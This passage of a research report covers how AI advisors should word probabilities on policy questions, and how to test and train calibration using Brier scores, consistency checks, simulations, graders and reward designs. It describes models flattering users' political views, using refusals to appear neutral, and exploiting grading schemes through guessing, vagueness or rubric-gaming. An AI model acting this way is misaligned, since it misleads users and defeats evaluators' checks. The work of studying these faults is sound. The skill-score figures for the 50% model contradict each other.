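The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's likelihood. This rating runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. An AI advisor could do the same to show whether a figure such as 60% rests on a lot of evidence or hardly any.

Readers may not interpret words for probability according to their official definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities these words conveyed. The estimates varied a lot, often differed from the official definitions, and depended on people's views about climate change. This suggests that supporters and opponents of a policy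 may read different probabilities into the same word.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues repeated an earlier test of how people interpret the IPCC's probability terms, using 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently understood the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their interpretations closer to the official ones and helped them tell the terms apart.

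A chatbot is even less likely than the IPCC to teach people its own definitions of terms, since hardly any users will look them up. It could still use the scale internally to keep its wording consistent, but it should give the number in the same sentence as the term. This is also the closest test so far to a policy question, because the statements were contested scientific judgements about large, uncertain effects, although they didn't address whether a policy would do more good than harm.

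### How should an advisor word its answer?

These experiments support some fairly specific advice, though it is an extrapolation from other subjects:

- Put a number next to any word that carries the verdict, such as "very probably (about 90%)". "Probably" alone is too vague, and people may dislike it.
- Give a best guess along with the range. People with strong views may otherwise choose the end they prefer. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted a range.
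- Say how wide the range is for the user's purposes, and whether it includes no effect.
- Attach each hedge to a particular claim and explain the reason for it. A general warning at the end costs trust and tells the reader little.
- Use one hedge per claim, and use similar phrases for the good and bad effects of a policy.
- Keep the answer short unless the user wants more, since length can make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

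There is less evidence about whether an answer should give its verdict before its reasons. The climate studies support putting numbers beside the words they explain, but they don't show which order is better. Putting the verdict first seems sensible, because many people will stop reading early, and those who see only the first of several effects may assume the net effect goes in the same direction. The verdict should include its main condition, such as "if income taxes paid for it".

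A poor answer to a question about basic income and jobs might be:

> I think a basic income would probably reduce employment, but I'm very uncertain about both this and the size of the effect.

The model could replace it with:

> A US basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by income taxes, would very probably reduce employment (about a 90% chance). My best guess is that the share of adults with jobs would fall by 5 percentage points after ten years, with a likely range of 0 to 10. That range is wide because no trial has included the taxes.

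The second answer is longer, but almost all of the extra words add information. It also fits the finding that people accept uncertain advice more readily than they accept an unsure adviser.

Some of this conflicts with developers' rules. OpenAI's 2025 default of avoiding percentages rules out the "90%", even though both the trust experiments and the climate studies support using numbers rather than words alone. But if the model is badly calibrated, "90%" may mislead people more than "probably" would. Anthropic's preference for presenting several perspectives on contested topics makes a short answer harder to write, although a verdict on the facts may need only one more sentence about values.

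### What nobody has tested

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read different answers to the same net-effect question, so we don't know whether people who ask about a social media ban prefer a verdict with a probability to a list of pros and cons, or which would leave them better informed. We also don't know whether a range still preserves trust when it includes both benefit and harm. The unemployment range of 17,000 to 215,000 came close to zero but didn't cross it. Many readers may take "somewhere between a gain of 3 points and a loss of 8" as an admission of ignorance.

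Researchers could test how well people understand such answers by comparing the model's probability estimate with what readers think that estimate is, which doesn't require knowing the policy's true effect. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that a reform will raise employment. One group could read a list of pros and cons, another "probably", another "80%", and a fourth "80%" with a range for the size of the effect. Each person would then guess the model's estimate and give their own.

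Asking readers for both the model's estimate and their own would separate misunderstanding from disagreement. If readers of the list say that the model's estimate is 50%, the list has misled them. If readers who were told "80%" report that figure correctly but put their own estimate at 60%, they have understood the answer and given it only some weight, which may be reasonable. The study should include both supporters and opponents of the reform, and the researchers should ask them again a few weeks later, when many will have forgotten the range and remember only the verdict.

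## How can an answer be tested when the true net effect is never observed?

Suppose a model predicts that a basic income will raise a country's unemployment rate by 2 points. The country introduces one, and five years later unemployment is 6%. Nobody can tell whether the prediction was right, because there is no identical country without the policy to compare it with. A verdict of "more good than harm" is even harder to check, because it also depends on how much weight one gives to each effect.

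A developer can still test parts of the answer by comparing the model's predictions with new research, early results of a reform and simulated societies. The developer can also check whether the answer is consistent and whether it changes with the user's politics, and have experts or other models evaluate it. A model could pass any one of these tests and still give bad advice.

### A score that penalises both failures

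Several of these tests produce Brier scores. The *skill score* builds in the comparison with the base rate:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ base-rate Brier score)

The base-rate Brier score is the score for always answering with the base rate, which is 0.25 if half the claims are true. The four models from the start of the report then score as follows:

| Model | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
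| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% sure, right 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Certain, right 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% sure, right 60% of the time | 0.36 | −0.44 |

The Brier skill score compares a model's squared error with the error from always forecasting the base rate, which is the share of claims that are true. A model that gives every claim the same probability can't score above zero, and a falsely confident model can score well below it. If 80% of the claims are true, always forecasting 80% gives an error of 0.16 and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25, so the model that always says 50% has a skill score of 1 − 0.25/0.16, or about −0.56.

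Even a perfect model may not reach a skill of 1, because the recorded outcomes can be wrong. If 10% of them are wrong, a model that assigns 100% probability to the true outcome every time has a Brier score of 0.10 and a skill of 0.6.

### Predicting studies that nobody has read yet

Researchers publish new estimates of policy effects every week, and a model can't have memorised a result that came out after its training data ended. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used such results to test six models. Without web access, the models read detailed plans that economists had registered before running their trials, and predicted 1,459 effects that later appeared in 36 papers.

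The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 effects from the 21 most recent papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives the average squared error, which works like a Brier score for sizes:

| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |

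By the same formula, GPT-6 Astra's skill is about 0.47 against predicting no effect and 0.39 against predicting the average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained 75% to 83%, much closer to the target than earlier tests of models' ranges would suggest.

This is the best evidence so far that models can predict the size of an effect as well as its sign. But of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 reported randomised trials, so a model could do well here without being able to predict general-equilibrium effects. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. The models were also given a full research plan, and tended to do better when the plan was longer, whereas most chatbot users supply one sentence.

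The test fails if the answers were in the model's training data. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) includes a case where this may have happened. Models predicted how much a payment would raise vaccination in Sweden, and GPT-4o predicted 4.2 percentage points, which matches the published estimate rather than the 4.7 found in the data the researchers had held back. Four other models, trained on similar experiments, predicted 45, 20, 8 and −5.

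Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that articles found through a date-limited search can also reveal later events. *SocietyBench* (2026) disguised real social events so that models couldn't recognise them, and the best of six models scored 75, compared with 50 for a trivial answer. As a precaution, Vivalt removed the papers each model had predicted best, up to half of the total, and the models still beat the average.

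### Early steps of a reform

A verdict on banning social media for under-16s depends heavily on how many of them leave the platforms, which surveys can measure within a year. A developer can ask the model for a forecast now and score it when the survey comes out. For a basic income, the developer might ask how many people will claim it and what it will cost in the first year.

Steps like claiming a basic income make better test questions than unemployment or teenagers' mood. Nobody could claim the income without the policy, so the baseline is zero and the number of claims is an effect of the policy.

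The questions also need to be hard enough. Bosse and colleagues used an AI to evaluate draft questions. Its criteria included whether more research should lead to a different forecast and whether the answer was still open. "Will the government publish a report on the ban?" would fail both criteria.

It takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A model that is 80% sure and right 80% of the time scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Over 25 questions, its average score has a standard error of 0.048, so its lead of 0.09 over always answering 50% could easily be luck. Over 100 questions, the standard error is 0.024, and luck is very unlikely. The developer needs more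 questions if many concern the same reform, because one surprise can make all those forecasts wrong.

A model could predict every one of these steps and still add them up wrongly.

### Do the parts of the answer fit together?

Some mistakes can be found without knowing the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) argued in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that when nobody can judge whether a model's decisions are correct, researchers can still check whether the decisions obey simple logical rules. For example, GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, but a record can only improve or stay the same.

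Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into ten tests of probabilities. Four of them are:

- The probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1.
- If A guarantees B, then B is at least as likely as A.
- P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B).
- P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B).

They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives a claim the probability *p* and its opposite *q*, the profit is:

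−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The result is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which the researchers counted as a failure. Probabilities of 95% and 15% also add up to 110% but give 0.03, because an error near certainty is more serious.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of opposites on more than half of the question pairs. Newer models do better, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks. The rule about P(A and B) is more useful for comparing forecasters. Violations of it correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the test of opposites. Part of the correlation may exist only because better models do better at everything.

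Consistency tests can miss empty agnosticism. A model that always says 50% passes seven of the ten. It fails the rule that P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B given A), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

Net-effect questions need extra checks, such as whether a model's probabilities for a rise, a fall and no noticeable change add up to 100%. A model that gives 62% to "the reform raises employment" and 38% to "the reform lowers employment" leaves no probability for "no noticeable change", the answer that models already tend to miss.

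The verdict should also be consistent with the channels. In the shorter working week example, the table implied a 62% chance that employment would rise, so a model that filled in that table and then wrote "very likely" would fail. If the model names a deciding assumption, the developer can tell it to suppose the assumption is false, then check whether the verdict reverses.

This kind of test works even for value weights. If a model gives a break-even weight, its verdict should flip when the user's stated weight crosses it. The test doesn't require deciding which weight is right.

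### Swapping the sides

A developer can ask a model the same question twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. If the model gives a social media ban a 75% chance of improving sleep when the parent asking supports the ban, but 55% when the parent opposes it, at least one of those figures is wrong.

The developers' own tests of even-handedness mostly have the model argue for each side in turn. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which tested six models on the same issues in different forms, reports that this approach misses a lot. When a user asked for advice instead of an argument, all six models shifted towards their own opinions, by very different amounts. On public policy, some agreed with almost anything the user believed, some kept to their own view and others abstained.

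*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes sycophantic models from opinionated ones by having the user state an opinion and, in a separate conversation, its opposite. It classes a model as sycophantic on a topic if the model agrees with each opinion more than 60% of the time, and as opinionated if the two rates of agreement differ by more than 40 percentage points.

A test should count refusals separately, because a model that often refuses can look neutral even if it flatters the user whenever it answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far a model's stance moved for each step in the user's political identity. On abortion, DeepSeek's stance moved by 1.53 points per step with refusals excluded, but by only 0.36 with each refusal scored as a 5, the midpoint. For Claude, the figures were 0.30 and 0.02.

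Swapping which option is the status quo takes more care, because changing a policy has costs. The Waterloo study found a strong preference for existing plans, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found several small effects and confirmed none of them when the prompt said that the "existing" label was random and switching was free. A good test question should state both conditions.

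Most of these tests use a single message, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agree more with users whose earlier conversations they can see. The developer should therefore repeat some pairs with a long conversation history. A model can still pass every version by giving everyone the same empty answer.

### Societies that researchers can rerun

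In a computer simulation, researchers can save a society at one moment, then run it forward with and without a change. In 2017 the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed testing human forecasters this way, using the strategy game *Civilization*. Two groups have now tested language models this way.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used Freeciv, a free game of the same type. Between 3 and 10 computer-controlled civilisations explore, trade, form alliances and fight for hundreds of turns. The researchers built 475 worlds and stopped each at four moments. The model reads a history of the world up to that point and does three kinds of task:

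- forecast quantities and events, such as each civilisation's population or whether a city will fall
- infer hidden facts, such as which civilisation is the most aggressive or how often disasters strike
- predict what an intervention would change

The researchers tested 11 interventions, including adding money to a treasury, destroying cities and making a civilisation more aggressive. For each one, they ran the world with the change, without it, and with a "placebo" change that should hardly matter. For example, they raised a personality trait by 90 points in the real version and by 3 in the placebo.

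They scored the predicted effects with a measure called *Capture*:

Capture = 1 − (sum of errors ÷ sum of actual effects)

Both sums ignore plus and minus signs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If an intervention adds 10 military units and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 and Capture is −0.5. The model got the direction right, but predicting no effect would have scored higher.

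Most models did worse than that simple rule. The table shows some results from when models could see the whole world. Forecasting skill compares a model's forecasts with extending the recent trend, and guessing the direction at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Forecasting skill | Direction of effect correct | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 57% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
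| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | +0.13 |

All 11 models had negative Capture in this setting. They were also tested with one civilisation's limited view and in worlds with different rules. Only one of the 33 scores was positive, Claude Opus 5's +0.01 with the limited view. Chance events make the runs diverge, so even a model with perfect knowledge of the game would score only about 0.39. But chance can't explain the negative scores, because a model could always get 0 by predicting no effect.

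The models overreacted. They changed their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for the real interventions, and of the predictions that got the direction right, 17% to 35% were more than twice the actual effect. Since the errors went both ways, shrinking every prediction by the same amount wouldn't fix them. An advisor with this fault would get the direction of most effects right but could still get the total wrong.

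Models that forecast well weren't always good at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but no better than gpt-oss-120b at predicting the direction of effects. In a test of only four models as advisers to another AI playing the game, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 seemed to help more than Kimi K3, which forecast better than either.

GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later and tested on a smaller sample, had the highest overall score of any unassisted model (36.6 out of 100, against 29.5 for Claude Opus 5), so newer models are improving. Overall scores also correlated with results on real forecasting leaderboards, although each comparison covered only four to six models.

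Models did better in an epidemic simulator. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how many people in a region of 5,000 would catch a disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. They ran each case 1,000 times to find the true range of outcomes. All 23 models they ranked beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Models probably did better here than in Freeciv because a vaccine has one large, familiar effect, while the effect of an intervention in Freeciv also depends on how rivals react. Most reforms are more like the Freeciv interventions, since their effects also depend on how people react.

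A good score in a simulation doesn't show that a model understands a real economy, but a simulation can expose faults that matter outside it. In the game Freeciv, the models' upper estimates were too low for distant dates. When the researchers tested the models on historical US measles data, actual cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, when well-calibrated forecasts would be exceeded at most 25% of the time.

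### How far do graders agree?

Only a reader can judge some qualities of an answer, such as whether it left out an obvious channel. Developers increasingly use another model as the reader. In its tests of political even-handedness, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the cases they both graded, while human graders agreed with each other on 85% in a similar comparison.

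These figures are less impressive than they seem, because two graders who each approved 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the graders are measuring the right thing. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is no consensus on how to measure political bias.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in some of the disagreements, GPT-5 rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

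Graders should do better with narrow questions than with "Is this a good answer?" *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes two faults that would be good to ask graders about. "Certainty matching" means sounding more or less sure than the evidence warrants in order to match the user. "False balance" means hedging a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people who disagree. The developer can also test the graders by planting answers with known faults. If a grader gives the same mark to a good answer and to a copy with the estimate removed, its marks are no use for judging answers about net effects.

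Nobody can check expert graders' estimates of a net effect either. To get around this, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split good forecasters into two groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to research the question properly, the best strategy is to do the same. On questions with known answers, these forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right.

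The researchers then had superforecasters estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this part only demonstrates the method, since nobody observed the true effects. The method can also reward a shared mistake, so it is a poor choice for a panel of AI models, most of which lean towards intervention and would agree for that reason. A human panel's median could serve as a reference answer, as long as the developer also records how much the panel disagreed.

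### A test set that a laboratory could build

The thresholds below are suggestions, and a laboratory should raise them as models improve.

| Items | Number | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Effects from studies released after training ended | 300, from at least 60 papers | Skill of 0.2 or more, and 80% ranges that contain 70–90% of results |
| Early steps of real reforms, such as take-up and cost | 150, from at least 50 reforms | Skill of 0.2 or more |
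| Linked probabilities, channel tables and value weights | 200 | Linked probabilities within 5 points of the rule, verdicts within 10 points of the table, and the right verdict for each stated weight |
| Mirrored questions (user's view, political side, status quo) | 100 of each | Average change under 5 points, and equal refusal rates |
| Interventions and placebos in simulated societies | 200 | Capture above 0, and placebo effects less than half the size of real ones |
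| Full answers to net-effect questions | 100, including 25 where the evidence supports no verdict | Expert graders find a verdict in at least 90% of the 75 and a specific reason for withholding one in at least 90% of the 25 |

The laboratory should use every suitable result from the papers it selects. Picking results by their outcome would change how common "no effect" is in the test and reward models for guessing the mix of outcomes. The laboratory should also separately report how well models predict "no effect", because a good average score could hide their weakness there.

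Before testing a real model, the laboratory should run the tests on two dummy models. One answers 50% to every question and lists both sides. The other gives the more common answer with 95% confidence. Both would pass the mirrored questions, so a model should have to pass every row, and a high score on one row should not offset a failure on another. If either dummy passes the whole set, the thresholds are too low.

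A model that passed could still be badly wrong about mass automation. None of the items measures the total effect of an unprecedented change on a real society, or any effect that takes decades to appear. Most cover outcomes that researchers can easily count, such as jobs and infections, so an answer could omit family life or political freedom and lose few marks. If an answer omits a causal channel that the expert graders have also overlooked, it loses no marks.

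## How can models be trained to answer this way?

A developer can turn many of these tests into rewards. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The usual scores push models towards false confidence, and some obvious corrections push them towards empty agnosticism.

### Why ordinary training produces both failures

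Language models first learn to predict text, and this stage often leaves them well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models makes overconfidence hard to remove. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 10% sure of an answer earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so always guessing gives it the best expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. In the tenth, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead it to score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

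*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating in each question how sure the model must be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

Human raters may also encourage overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier research, notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train reward models to predict what raters will like, so these models learn the same preference.

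On political questions, training can reward vagueness instead of guessing. Suppose an informative answer about the minimum wage earns 1 point more than a vague one, but loses 20 points if a reviewer flags it as partisan. The model then scores higher on average by being vague whenever the chance of a flag is above 5%. This is an inference from incentives, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that models learn to guess.

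Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can also go too far. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks for expressing uncertainty, the same as for a correct answer. As described, it would give full marks to a model that answered "I don't know" to every question. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, didn't go that far, but it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in a test of obscure facts. It mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

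A smaller reward for admitting ignorance works better in principle. If admitting ignorance earns 0.3 points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer whenever it is more than 30% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward controls how a model trades accuracy against false claims.

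### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

None of these rewards asks for a probability, which an answer about net effects usually needs. Suppose a model believes that a claim has probability *p* of being true, but states *q*. Let *y* be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward be −(*q* − *y*)², which is the Brier score with a minus sign. The model's expected reward is:

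−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the model states. It is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the probability it believes. A model that is 70% sure has an expected score of −0.21 if it states 70%, −0.25 if it states 50% and about −0.27 if it states 95%.

Squaring the gap between *q* and *y* is essential. If the penalty were the gap itself, the expected penalty would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *q* rises whenever *p* is above one-half, so a model that was 51% sure would minimize its expected penalty by claiming to be certain.

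The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), shrinks as the model finds evidence that moves *p* away from 50%, so the reward also encourages research. But this incentive is weak in the middle of the range, where moving from a well-founded 50% to a well-founded 60% gains only 0.01 points, while moving from 80% to 90% gains 0.07. Many net-effect questions fall in the middle, so a developer may need to give them extra weight.

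### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this penalty with ordinary grading. They call the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how sure it should be and states a confidence *q*. If *y* is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

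*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With it, a calibrated model's expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², where *p* is the probability that its answer is right, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected score.

Some other scores that reward honest probabilities would fail here because they can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the squared penalty were replaced with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

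The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the model trained with RLCR to the untrained model and to one trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The "gap" is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

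| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Gap | Accuracy on six other tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the gap on familiar questions with very little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, it halved the gap, while the right-or-wrong reward widened it. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced its gap on familiar questions only from 37 to 34 points, so most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward. But RLCR's remaining gap of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers on those tests often added up to more than 100%.

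This reward can still produce empty agnosticism on hard questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. With a reward equivalent to RLCR's, a model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. It had little incentive to guess, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05² = 0.0025. Adding another point for a right answer raised that expected reward to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

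### Training on forecasts

Forecasting questions are closer to policy questions than quiz questions with known answers are, because the model has to weigh incomplete evidence. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, along with news headlines from before a chosen date, and later added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes would have taught it the outcomes.

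On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. Training also reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 6.2 points.

In one version, however, the model became severely overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts within 10 points of 0% or 100%. The reward was sound, but a common training method distorted it. The method compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary.

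Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out the effect of this division. Take an event with a 90% chance, and suppose the model's answers cluster around 90%. If the event doesn't happen, small differences between the answers change the penalty about nine times as much as if it does. The division therefore gives the unlikely outcome about one-ninth of its proper weight, and training pushes the model towards:

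0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1/9) ≈ 99%

The distortion grows as the answers rise. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, their model's share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues found that removing it significantly improved their model's probabilities but not how often its favoured answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Newer systems also learn to search for evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a model to research 1,028 events and forecast each one at several dates. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 2). When they kept the forecasting model the same and gave it the articles the trained model had found instead, the score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to turn evidence into probabilities.

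In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to research 2,113 questions, which reduced its calibration gap from 18.5 to 12.8 points. The trained model scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better), but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250. The researchers made the questions hard by leaving out any that the market had nearly settled, but the market price still scored 0.189. Training had mostly corrected the model's overconfidence, and its forecasts still contained little information.

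Forecasts of events also can't teach a model what a policy *causes*, as the example of the towns and their subsidies showed. A developer should therefore add the results of new trials and penalize the model by the squared gap between the predicted and measured effects. As before, the model's best prediction is the mean of its probability distribution over possible results. Chance errors in a trial don't change this, as long as they average out to zero. Selective publication would teach the model to predict striking results, so the developer should use every result from trials that researchers registered in advance.

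News reports could supply questions about the early steps of reforms. Chandak and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 articles into 52,000 forecasting questions. Over 40% of the questions they had selected revealed the answer in their wording, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse.

### Rewarding what the reader learns

A full answer about a basic income contains many claims, so no single outcome shows whether the answer was good. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates long text indirectly, through its readers' forecasts. It calls a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read the model's text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

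They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into one. A claim that appeared in 90% of the paragraphs became a claim with about 90% confidence. Llama then learned to write in this style.
2. Llama wrote a paragraph about a topic without seeing the question that would follow. A reader received the paragraph and the question, and gave a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader had given to the correct answer.

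A program trained to imitate a reader replaced human readers, who would have been slow and expensive to use. In the final tests, both human and simulated readers were much better calibrated after reading this model's text than after reading text from a model trained only to be correct, and they were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and medical questions. The model also gave fairly well-calibrated confidence levels for claims in biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on.

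This method suits long policy answers because one reward penalises both failures. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance that a social media ban would make most under-16s close their accounts:

| What the answer leads the reader to believe | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 50%, after a list of points on each side | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.50 |
| 99%, after a falsely confident verdict | −0.93 |

A developer could have the model answer a parent's question about the ban, then ask readers to forecast several measurable results, such as how many children will still have accounts after a year and whether a trial will find that they sleep longer. Because the model wouldn't know the forecasting questions in advance, leaving out an important channel would lower its score, as would a badly chosen probability word.

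Yeh and colleagues represent a hedged statement as a spread of perceived probabilities instead of a single number, because readers interpret the same word differently. In training, a developer could use several simulated readers with different interpretations. Suppose the right probability is 70%, but half the readers take "probably" to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%. Their average is right, but the disagreement lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.2² = 0.04 points. A model could avoid this loss by writing "probably (about 70%)".

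This training can still go wrong. Band and colleagues attribute part of one version's high accuracy on biographies to a larger share of imprecise claims, which are easier to get right. Their main model's biography of a racing-car designer ended with the claim that it was "certain" the designer had had a profound impact on the sport. The policy equivalent would be "a basic income would affect many people's working lives". Asking readers for specific numbers should discourage such imprecise claims.

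Simulated readers are also more attentive than real ones. They won't skip later paragraphs or overlook a range, so the reward should penalize length, and the developer should regularly test the answers on people. Band and colleagues told their human readers to ignore what they already knew, but people with strong views on immigration or taxes won't do that.

### Principles, examples and ritual caveats

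Developers also train models on written principles, because some qualities of a good answer, such as separating facts from values, can't be checked against later events. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described one method in *Constitutional AI*. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training. A principle for net-effect questions might be "Give the most informative verdict that the evidence supports, and name the assumption most likely to reverse it."

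Developers can also train a model to imitate good answers. This teaches format well, but it can teach false confidence if the experts who wrote the examples knew more than the model does. A model that imitates "Germany's minimum wage reduced employment by 45,000 to 68,000 jobs" may learn to produce precise figures for countries it knows nothing about. Band and colleagues' first step reduces this risk because it bases the confidence in each example on the model's own repeated answers.

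Damani and colleagues found another drawback when they trained one version of their model on 500 sample analyses of uncertainty, written by a stronger model, before reinforcement learning on maths problems. On unfamiliar tests, this extra step reduced the calibration gap from 25 to 18 points, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

A *rubric* is a list of features that earn marks. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for mentioning the baseline, the deciding assumption, the range of uncertainty, the user's values and what would change the verdict. A model could collect all five with a paragraph like this:

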